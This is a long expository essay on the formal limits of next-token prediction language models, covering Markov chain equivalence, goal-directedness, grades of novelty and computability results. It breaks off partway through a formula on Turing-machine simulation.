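# Formal limits of next-token prediction models: what they imply for agency and novelty

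## What is a next-token prediction model, and which limits are claimed for it?

A large language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To produce a reply, the software around the model picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a marker for the end of the reply.

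People have drawn large conclusions from that description. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, say that the view that these systems are "just" next-token predictors is popular among AI modelers. They point out that if this view is right, it is hard to see how such a system could pose a serious threat or be more than a clever gimmick. The two inferences that matter most here are that a next-token predictor cannot pursue goals and that it cannot produce anything new. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, quotes a claim close to the second in guidance from SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which describes these systems as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

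### How a model generates a sentence

The pieces of text are called tokens. A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, splits text into whole words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks, and the splits need not fall at meaningful boundaries. For example, Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokenizer treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into two. They think such inconsistencies largely explain why language models can struggle with long sums.

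Suppose the text so far is "The cat is". With invented but plausible figures, four steps might go like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is | on | 0.2 |
| The cat is on | the | 0.6 |
| The cat is on the | mat | 0.5 |
| The cat is on the mat | full stop | 0.5 |

The probability of the whole continuation is the product, 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03. In general, for a text of $T$ tokens,

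$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

An autoregressive model generates text by this formula, with each token conditional on those before it. The formula is the chain rule of probability and holds for any distribution over texts, including that of texts a good novelist might write. For this reason, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats repeated next-token prediction as statistically equivalent to generating the whole document. The chain rule does not guarantee that a real network can learn the right conditional probabilities.

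At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the candidates after "The cat is on the" are "mat" at 50%, "sofa" at 30% and "roof" at 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, "mat" rises to about 66% and "roof" falls to about 11%. At a temperature of 2, "mat" is at about 42% and "roof" at about 26%. The model is the same at both settings. Lin thinks people overlook this when they call language models the average of the internet, since bland output usually reflects low temperatures, cautious later training and uniform instructions, all of which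 are product choices.

The model can also take in only a limited amount of text. Its context window is the largest number of tokens that can affect one step, and when a conversation exceeds it, the software must cut or split the earlier part.

### Base model, post-trained model and agent system

"The model" can mean at least three different things, and arguments about limits often slide between them.

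The base model is what comes out of pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters (its weights) to make existing text as probable as possible. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard loss, which for one text is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

For the continuation about the cat, the four terms are 1.61, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.69. Before rounding, they add up to 3.51, which is the negative logarithm of 0.03. Training therefore scores each token separately, and the sum of these scores is the score for the whole text. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, which is called teacher forcing, but in use it has to continue from its own output.

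Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that the term, in its strict sense, refers only to a function that maps a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next token. The function does nothing until a programmer puts it in a loop that samples from it. Shanahan wrote the note partly because readers had read his earlier paper as supporting the "just a next-token predictor" view, which he rejects.

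Post-training changes the weights again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Millière and Buckner describe it, people first rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model so that its responses, each scored as a whole, get higher predicted scores. Training can also use other rewards, such as whether an answer is correct. Lin stresses that this training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is wrong to imagine a neutral predictor with a filter on top. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the change to the history of Play-Doh, which its makers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later reworked as a toy. On their account, Play-Doh is a toy because it was later optimized to be one, and merely using it as a toy would not have been enough.

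An agent system is a language model in a loop with tools, stored memory and feedback. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes how the loop works. At each turn, the model receives the user's request, the latest observation from the environment and a summary of earlier results. It usually outputs some reasoning and code that calls a tool. A program runs the code, and the result goes into the next input. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but the added components can improve accuracy. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions on which GPT-4's accuracy improved by 32.6 to 49.0% when its prompts included retrieved documents.

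### The three properties

Critics infer limits from three formal properties. The first is the finite context. The next token depends only on the current input, so the model is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Because the vocabulary and context window are finite, the chain has finitely many states. The second property is the training objective, which scores one token at a time. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, attributes the persistent failures of current models to structural problems in that framework. One such problem is that greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss a more probable sequence. If token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, that path has probability 0.18. If token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, the path through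 B has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding picks A. The third property is that pretraining fits the model to existing text, most of it written by people.

These properties do not apply equally to all three kinds of system.

| Property | Base model | Post-trained model | Agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite context | Yes | Yes | Yes for each call, but files and databases can carry information between calls |
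| Training scores one token at a time | Yes | Only in part: reinforcement learning scores whole responses | As for the model inside it |
| Fitted to existing text | Yes | Only in part: rewards also act on text that the model generated | As for the model inside it, though tool results can bring in information found in no training text |

Generating one token at a time applies to every column and is separate from training that way. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that the literature conflates the two, blaming failures interchangeably on next-token prediction in general and on an autoregressive model's inability to backtrack.

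### What counts as pursuing a goal

The word "goal" can lead to arguments about consciousness and desire. Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that agent systems act intentionally, partly because they hold that intention requires consciousness. A less demanding definition is enough for most of the claims at issue, and it can be tested. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is legitimate to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they measure how much it helps.

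Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse, which allows for mistakes, predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. A model that gives each direction a 50% chance averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. This fits Shanahan's point that the question of goals only becomes interesting once something acts on the bare function's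 output.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This is partly right, because the score depends on which outcome the investigator proposes and which variables count as decisions. Saying that a system "has goals" therefore means little until someone names the outcome. But a measure relative to a named outcome can still distinguish the mouse that finds the cheese from the one that wanders.

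A single run of successful behaviour may be luck or habit, so it also matters whether the behaviour survives a disturbance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reports a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari on which purely reactive behaviour scores zero and a system reaches level three when it keeps its goal across distractions or moderate disturbances. The combined working definition is that behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that assuming the system pursues some outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance, and continues to do so when circumstances change. This definition is easy to meet, since even a thermostat does so to a small degree, and it leaves open whether a system has any experience of wanting.

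### Four grades of novelty

"New" is at least as hard to define. In the weakest sense, it means a new string, a sequence of tokens that does not occur in the training data. New strings are easy to produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens, and nearly all of them are both new and gibberish.

The next grade is a new valid string, which is also correct or acceptable by the standard of the task, such as a program that passes its tests or a grammatical sentence that answers the question. There is a wide gap between this grade and the previous one. Boden (2009) made this point in *Computer Models of Creativity* about older programs, which could combine stored concepts "until kingdom come" but could not discard the worthless combinations.

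A new idea must be more than a new instance of a familiar type. Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and she distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an idea new to the person is one that appears in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. This can be hard to establish, and an idea that meets this standard may still not be new in history, because a researcher may have known it for years without publishing it.

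The highest grade is a new question or framework, which changes what people can ask or what counts as an answer. Non-Euclidean geometry is a standard example.

Boden's better-known distinction is between three ways that ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities under fixed rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as exploratory. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the three as operations in a search: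 changing the source of the material, the candidate solution, or the rules that decide which solutions are allowed.

Roughly, combination and exploration lead to new valid strings and new ideas, and transformation leads to new frameworks. The match is loose, because a new question can arise inside an old framework. Transformation also doesn't deserve all the prestige, since Boden thought that exploration makes up the vast majority of what even historically creative artists and scientists do. She admitted that no clear line divides the two, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that her scheme centred on a human creator and works less well for systems that produce so much so quickly. This is a reason to apply her labels with care, but it matters less for the four grades, which classify the product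 regardless of who or what made it.

### The common form of the arguments

Most arguments from these properties to a limit have the same structure. One argument is that a language model with a bounded window is a Markov chain, no Markov chain can pursue a goal, and therefore no language model can pursue a goal. The first premise is mathematical. The step to a limit depends entirely on the second, the bridging premise, because goals are not part of the definition of a Markov chain. A similar argument about planning is that training scores one token at a time, a system trained that way cannot learn to look ahead, and so it cannot plan. For novelty, the bridging premise is that a model fitted to existing text can only reproduce what is already in that text or, at most, interpolate within it.

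In a careful recent version of the argument, Franceschelli and Musolesi grant that agent systems can be creative in the combinational and exploratory senses, but doubt that they can be creative in the transformational sense. Some agents now write their own tools, which might seem to let them escape the conventions of a field, but those tools are still written by a language model. Franceschelli and Musolesi think this suggests that agents cannot depart from what exists in the way transformation requires, because a language model is a probabilistic model of human language. They allow an exception where later training has pushed the model away from the human pattern. However, they need further support for the claim that a probabilistic model of human language cannot break the rules of a domain, since many people who learned everything they know from other people have broken such rules.

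Millière and Buckner call the unsupported version of this argument the Redescription Fallacy. One could equally argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. In their view, such an argument works only with evidence that the type of system described is inherently incapable of the thing in question. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related charge that the slogan confuses levels of optimization.

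The bridging premises may still be true, and some critics try to supply evidence for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan, for example, built a counterexample so that the vague intuition that next-token predictors are ill-suited to planning could be checked. A claim that no system with a given property can do something needs a proof, and a single system that has the property and does it refutes the claim. A claim that such systems rarely do it needs experiments that count successes and failures, and one spectacular success is little evidence against it. In either case, the test has to use the same kind of system, and the same grade of novelty or kind of goal, as the conclusion.

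## In what sense is a language model a Markov chain?

Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because a player's next position depends on the square she is on, not on how she got there. Whether a process is Markov depends on what counts as its state. Language is not Markov if the state is just the last word, because the right next word can depend on something from ten pages ago. But a language model's output is Markov by construction if the state is everything the model can take in.

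*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens as a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences of one to $K$ tokens. Each step adds one token at the end and, if the window is full, drops the oldest one. The model's next-token probabilities are the probabilities of moving to each of the $T$ states reachable in one step, and every other move has probability zero. According to HLRS's outline of such a proof, *Transformers as Markov processes*, the proof must show that the number of states is finite, that the output depends only on the last $K$ tokens, and perhaps also that the probabilities stay the same from step to step. They do stay the same, because the weights don't change while the model generates text.

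The smallest interesting case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01 the chain can move to 010 or 011. From 010, which fills the window, it can move to 100 or 101. The full table of probabilities, called the transition matrix, has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which only 28 can differ from zero. In general the share of non-zero entries is

$$\frac{T-1}{T^K-1},$$

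which is one seventh here and falls extremely fast as the window grows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of the same length, there are about $10^{500,000}$ states, and each leads to only 100,000 others. For comparison, the observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms. So the matrix is a way of describing the model and could never be a way of building it.

The result holds for any autoregressive model, whatever its internal structure, including an untrained network with random weights that outputs gibberish. We therefore can't infer much from it about what a working chatbot can do.

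### If the chain ran forever

Most of the mathematics of Markov chains is about the long run. If a huge number of copies of the model are generating text, and the share of copies in each state stays the same from one step to the next, those shares form a stationary distribution. Every chain with finitely many states has at least one. The stationary distribution is unique only if there is a single set of states in which the chain can end up. The chain converges to that distribution only if it also doesn't move through the set in a fixed cycle, such as visiting one half of the states on even steps and the other half on odd steps.

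Zekri and colleagues prove that their chain meets both conditions. At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. The model can therefore get from any full window to any other in exactly $K$ steps, by generating the new window's tokens in order. The shorter states occur only at the start. A window that contains the same token $K$ times can follow itself, so the chain cannot be periodic. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every prompt.

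Taken literally, this means that every possible window has some probability, so a language model is not limited to repeating strings from its training data. But this establishes only the weakest form of novelty, a new string.

How fast the chain converges is another matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps, and let $\pi_j$ be the stationary probability of state $j$. After $n$ steps from state $i$,

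$$\left|P(\text{state } j \text{ after } n \text{ steps})-\pi_j\right|\le(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}.$$

A longer window makes the guarantee weaker, and a larger $\varepsilon$ makes it stronger. Raising the temperature increases $\varepsilon$ because it moves probability towards unlikely tokens.

Zekri and colleagues tested this on the 14-state case. They trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit was 0 if the previous three added up to an even number, and otherwise 1. They then gave the network all 14 possible inputs and read off the whole transition matrix. Its stationary distribution gave much more probability to the states in the training sequence. The chain took about 300 steps to converge at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps. The slow convergence at low temperature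 makes sense because the rule generates only patterns that repeat after at most four digits, and a model at low temperature follows such a pattern with almost no errors.

It is much less clear that the long run matters for real models. From any full window, the probabilities of reaching the $T^K$ possible windows sum to one, so the smallest, $\varepsilon$, is at most $1/T^K$. With a vocabulary and window of 100,000, that is $10^{-500,000}$, and the convergence bound only starts to fall after about $10^{500,000}$ windows of text. When Zekri and colleagues compare the toy model with three real ones, they set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, which is too large for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens even with a window of two. Real chains may converge faster than the bound guarantees, but the bound guarantees nothing useful about any text that anyone will ever read.

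They also suggest reading the stationary distribution as a proxy for the model's understanding of language. That is hard to accept, because this distribution is the same for every prompt, and a language model is useful only if its answer depends on the prompt.

### Where real systems depart from the idealisation

In practice, a chatbot ends its reply with a special stop token. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out that if nothing can follow this token, the process can't reach every state from every other, so it loses ergodicity, the property that gives a chain a single long-run distribution. If each finished text counts as a separate final state, there are infinitely many stationary distributions, because any mix of finished texts stays as it is, and the prompt affects where the chain ends up. If all finished texts count as one state, the stationary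 distribution is unique but uninformative, since it puts all its probability on the text having ended. The theorem of Zekri and colleagues applies to a model that never stops, which Meister and colleagues call an "infinite babbler".

Developers also rarely sample from the full list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero, but the proof requires every token to have a positive probability. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the process is still a Markov chain after such a cut. However, it is no longer guaranteed to have a single long-run distribution.

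For example, suppose a model has learned the toy rule so well that it always gives the correct digit a probability of 95%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 then keeps only the correct digit. Starting from 000, the model writes zeros forever, and from 111 it writes ones. From 010 it alternates between 010 and 101. From 001 it goes through 011, 110 and 100 and back to 001. There are now four separate cycles, each with its own stationary distribution, and the prompt determines which one the model follows. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves more generally that greedy decoding always ends in a cycle. Because there are finitely many windows, the model must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from there it repeats itself exactly.

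Experiments with larger models also find that the starting point can matter for a long time. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, each time starting from the previous output. Some runs settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended, depending on factors such as the temperature and the first sentence. Farid studied repetition loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. Each repetition makes the next more likely, up to a limit, because the repeated text becomes part of the context. Larger models needed a higher temperature to escape such loops.

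High temperatures help a chain move between states. In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), the states were single words, and at high temperature 630 of the 645 words that GPT-5 nano produced were mutually reachable. But high temperatures can also ruin the text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) covers a different type of model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a passage. At a temperature of 0.1, a passage about rabies kept much of its meaning for thousands of steps. Above 2, the output was nonsense, so a user would not want fast convergence.

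Agent systems also depart from the closed chain because, in Pakniyat's account, a tool's result enters the context as a jump from outside. The model's transition matrix does not determine what a search engine returns. Including the search engine and the rest of the environment in the state can restore the Markov property, but the chain then describes much more than the language model. Pakniyat also stresses that the chain alone doesn't determine whether answers are correct. Determining that requires a way to evaluate them and assumptions about the particular model and task.

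### How a language model differs from an n-gram table

Calling a language model a Markov chain often works as a put-down because people associate the term with much simpler text generators. According to *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024), language was one of the examples that led Andrey Markov to the idea, and in 1913 he published a study of letter sequences in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon later used Markov chains to generate text.

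An n-gram model is a table of this kind. It gives the probability of each next token after the last $n-1$ tokens, usually based on how often that token followed them in some body of text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) sets out the proof that every such table defines a Markov chain on contexts, by the same step of adding a token and dropping the oldest. As the forum user saithound fairly says, a Markov chain is one whether a lookup table or a transformer implements it, so some of the same mathematics applies to both, but they are not otherwise similar.

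A table and a network differ mainly in how they handle contexts that are not in the training data. A table needs an entry for each context. With 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion contexts of just three tokens, and most never occur in any collection of text. A table of raw counts gives no probabilities for those, so the usual solution is to use shorter contexts, which discards information. A network computes its probabilities from weights that all contexts share, so training on one sentence affects its predictions for others. This matters because almost every long prompt is new. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's matrix has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, while its training text had about $5\times10^{11}$ tokens, so a model that learned the matrix entry by entry would learn almost none of it.

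They also ran an experiment that bears on this difference, giving several models a sequence of numbers from a random Markov chain and measuring how well each model inferred the chain's probabilities from the prompt alone. With three states, Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, did about as well as simply counting transitions. With 700 states, it did better than counting. The 700-state chain came from a random walk along a line, so neighbouring states behave alike. A learner that treats 351 as similar to 350 can use this similarity, unlike a method that counts each state's transitions separately. With three states, the error of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly as the theory predicts, in proportion to one over the square root of the sequence length, while the older Llama 2 models deviated from this pattern.

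### From "Markov chain" to "cannot reason"

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues most carefully that the equivalence implies a limit. Højer starts from dictionary-like definitions of reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, and contrasts this with a language model, which is a function from contexts to probabilities. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in that function.

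Højer describes two such regularities. First, a change that preserves the logic of a prompt, such as swapping one name for another, should hardly change the model's predictions. Second, when a conclusion follows from the prompt by some rule, the model should give it a probability close to one. If the prompt states that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, and the model gives "Moby is a mammal" a probability of 0.97, it falls short by 0.03. Training rewards the model for matching text and does not enforce either regularity, so both hold only approximately. Højer concludes that language models are "statistical pattern matchers" and not "genuine reasoners".

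These two measures are useful, but they show that the Markov property isn't what supports the conclusion. A program that applies the rule about whales without error to every prompt that fits in its window is also a Markov chain on the same states, and its shortfall is zero. The support comes from the claim about training and from studies in which models failed simple problems. Those are findings about particular models and may not hold for later ones. A regularity's origin in data also doesn't show that it can't be logical, since children learn long division largely from examples. People fail the first test too. Højer takes the principle of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who are famous for showing how often human decisions violate it.

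Højer concedes that simple Markov models are much less expressive than modern language models, and that writing out intermediate steps makes a model strictly more expressive. The paper is about reasoning and draws no conclusion about goals.

*Can LLMs think?* (Wegner, 2025), an essay in the form of a debate with Google's chatbot Gemini, mentions goals. Wegner argues that any trained language model has an exact equivalent in a giant lookup table, which does no meaningful computation. He‌ considers it odd to say that only one of two implementations of the same function thinks, and concludes that the language model doesn't think either. Wegner adds that one could answer some prompts from the table and others from the network, in any proportion, so there is no fact about what the model "really" does inside.

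Gemini objected that the table could not physically exist and that the network is a compact version of it that generalises. Wegner replied that straight lines don't physically exist either but are still useful for understanding things, and that a table matching the network on every input also matches it on new ones. The second reply is correct, but only because someone would have to run the network on every possible input to fill in the table, since the table can't generalise on its own.

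A bigger problem is that the argument works equally well for a chess program. There are finitely many chess positions, so a table could list the program's move in each, but nobody concludes that the program can't play chess. Wegner also asserts without argument that language models have no goals. If goals are defined by behaviour, the equivalence would even count against him, because if a network's behaviour is goal-directed, a table that behaves identically is equally goal-directed.

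Less formal versions of this argument are common online. In one forum exchange, a user called measurablefunc took the equivalence between language models and Markov chains to show that language models are just another algorithm, and that marketing had mystified anyone who saw more in them. Another user, calf, replied that the vast majority of Markov chains don't produce readable English. This reply identifies the gap in the inference. Measurablefunc inferred, from language models' membership in an enormous class, a limit that most people would expect only of its simplest members.

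### Every finite computer fits the description

A computer with one gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits, so it has $2^{8,000,000,000}$ possible memory states, or about $10^{2.4\text{ billion}}$. This is far more than the $10^{500,000}$ states of the language model above. If the computer runs a fixed program without outside input, its next state depends only on its present one, so it is a Markov chain in which every transition probability is zero or one. Adding a source of random numbers would allow probabilities in between. With outside input, the next state depends on both the present state and the input, as in an agent system.

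So if no Markov chain could pursue a goal, neither could a chess program, a thermostat's controller or an autopilot. Some philosophers would accept that, because they think no computer has goals in the proper sense. But their argument then applies to computers in general and doesn't depend on language models predicting tokens.

The blog post *LLMs and Markov Chains* (2025) argues that anyone who dismisses language models as rolling dice over word sequences needs to say what humans do that is substantially different or better. Brains may be Markov chains too, but that claim requires more assumptions than the same claim about language models. The brain's present physical state would have to contain everything about the past that affects its future, with memories stored in its current structure. Sensory signals would have to be treated either as external input or as part of a larger state that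 includes the surroundings. Growth and ageing would also have to be part of the state, so that the same rules apply throughout life. These assumptions would make the brain Markov, but a finite number of states also requires that differences below some scale have no effect on what the brain does, perhaps because noise swamps them. All of these assumptions are plausible on a physical view of the mind, but they have not been proved.

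Even if it is true, people still differ from language models. A language model's state is the text in its window, while a person's next word can depend on a childhood memory that appears nowhere in their last 100,000 words. Meister and colleagues mention a separate reason to doubt that human language is Markov in its words. Many linguists hold that its grammar allows clauses inside clauses without limit, although research suggests that people don't use this in practice. Knowing that a model is Markov isn't enough to determine how its bounded window affects the computations it can perform.

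### A corridor with a goal

A small example tests the inference to "no goals". A walker starts in the first cell of a five-cell corridor, with a goal in the last cell. At each step, it moves one cell towards the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise moves one cell back. If it tries to move back from the first cell, it stays there. Its next position depends only on its present one, so the walker is a Markov chain for any $p$.

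Let $h_i$ be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell $i$ to the next one. From the first cell, $h_1=1/p$. From any later cell, the walker takes one step, and with probability $1-p$ that step goes the wrong way and it has to make up two cells, so

$$h_i=1+(1-p)(h_{i-1}+h_i),\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i=\frac{1+(1-p)h_{i-1}}{p}.$$

| Chance of a step towards the goal | Cell 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Total |
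|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

A walker that heads for a goal and one that reaches it by chance both have the Markov property, and they differ only in their transition probabilities.

It is fair to object that the 0.9 walker merely has a habit of going right. If someone puts it back in the second cell, it heads for the goal again, but if they move the goal to the first cell, it keeps walking the wrong way. It therefore does poorly by the working definition of goal-directed behaviour, which depends on whether the behaviour survives a change in circumstances. But it is easy to build a Markov chain that does better. Its state consists of the walker's position and the goal's position, which gives 25 states, and the walker steps towards the goal wherever it is.

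A language model could carry a goal in two places, which correspond to the two walkers. Training can build a tendency into the weights, and so into the transition probabilities, as with the walker that always goes right. The goal can also be in the prompt, which is part of the state, as with the walker that tracks the goal's position. Then the model can lose the goal when the prompt drops out of the context window, unless later text restates it.

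Optimal behaviour can also form a Markov chain. In a Markov decision process, an agent sees the full state, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state whose probabilities depend only on the old state and the action. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, then by a standard theorem some optimal policy depends only on the present state. When an agent follows this policy, the whole process becomes a Markov chain. If the corridor's floor is slippery and one step in ten goes the wrong way, the best policy is to always try to step towards the goal, which produces exactly the 0.9 walker. An agent that can't see the full state may have to remember what it saw earlier. For a language model, that means keeping a record in the window or in a file it can reread.

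## What can a model with a bounded context window compute?

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a bounded context window is a finite-state machine, provided that it always picks the same token after the same text, as it does at a temperature of zero. A turnstile is one of the simplest finite-state machines. It is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and nothing else in its history affects what it does next.

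The proof uses the same states as the Markov chain, one for each possible content of the window. When a user or a tool adds a token, the machine treats it as an input, like the coin, and moves to the state for the new window. Conversely, a model with a window of only two tokens can imitate any finite-state machine. One token names the machine's current state, the other is the latest input, and the model writes the name of the next state. For example, "locked" followed by "coin" leads to "unlocked". Each state requires its own token, so the model needs a large vocabulary to imitate a complicated machine.

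### Brackets of any depth

Some tasks, such as checking whether brackets match, need more memory as the input gets longer, and no finite-state machine can do them for inputs of every length. Suppose a machine has 1,000 states and could be given any row of 1 to 1,001 opening brackets. There are more possible rows than states, so two of them, say those with 400 and 700 brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If 400 closing brackets follow, it gives the same answer in both cases, although the brackets match only in the first. The argument works for any finite number of states. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, list other tasks of this kind, such as recognising palindromes and checking the addition of two binary numbers.

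A real model has so many states that this limit hardly matters. With one type of bracket, the model only has to keep a running count, which it can write into its window as it reads. Twenty digits are enough to count more brackets than people have ever typed. With both round and square brackets, the model also has to store their order, which takes about one bit per open bracket. A window of 100,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of the same size, can hold about 1.7 million bits. The theorem therefore allows brackets nested more than a million deep, while ordinary computer code rarely goes beyond a dozen. If a model fails on brackets nested twenty deep, its finite number of states is not the cause.

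### One pass through the network and many passes

The finite-state proof takes the model's choice of each token as given, but how complicated that choice can be depends on the network. Most language models are transformers, which send every token in the window through a fixed number of layers. The work within a layer runs in parallel across the tokens, but each layer needs the results of the one before. A network with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work to produce a token, regardless of the prompt's length.

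William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that one such pass can compute no more than a circuit of threshold gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. These circuits can multiply numbers, sort lists and match several types of bracket. But complexity theorists believe they can't follow arbitrarily long chains of steps in which each step depends on the last, such as tracking the order of five cups while someone keeps swapping them. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can do this for any number of swaps. So a bounded window and a fixed number of layers impose different limits, and each allows some computations that the other rules out.

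A model can get round the limit on a single pass by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new token brings another pass, which can start from what the model has already written. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do everything a finite-state machine can, including track the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, such as the square of the length, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, as Qiao, Yu and colleagues note in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026). These problems include finding the shortest route on a map and checking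 a formal proof.

Cui and colleagues set out two assumptions that the result depends on. The window must hold the input and all the written steps, and the precision of the numbers inside the network must grow with the logarithm of that total. For an input of 1,000 tokens and a method whose number of steps is the square of the input length, the window must hold 1,001,000 tokens, and about 20 bits are enough to number every position. For 2,000 tokens, the figures are 4,002,000 tokens and about 22 bits. The extra precision is small, but the required window soon exceeds that of any particular model, so the theorem is about a series of ever-larger models.

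### A loop that lets the text outgrow the window

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. It works on one cell of an endless tape at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, and a system that can simulate one is Turing-complete.

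Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got universal computation from a language model without changing its weights, by changing how software feeds it text. In ordinary use, text that drops out of the window has no further effect. Their software keeps the whole text and starts by showing the model only the beginning. It adds the model's output to the far end, then moves the window forward by one token, so output stored beyond the window later comes back into view. This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963.

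This can imitate a Turing machine's tape. For example, in the text "abCd", the capital letter marks the cell where the machine is working. The model reads two letters at a time and copies the first, as a capital if the second is a capital and in lower case otherwise.

| Step | Text | Letters the model reads | Letter added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abCd | ab | a |
| 2 | bCda | bC | B |
| 3 | CdaB | Cd | c |
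| Result | daBc | | |

The capital has moved from C to B, one place to the left. Moving right is much harder, because the model rewrites each letter after seeing the letter to its right, so information can only travel left. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by sending a fast signal and a slow one leftwards round the loop, like the second and minute hands of a clock, until the slow one arrives at the cell to the right of where it began. For a text of $n$ symbols, one move to the right takes

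$$n(n-1)^2+n+1$$

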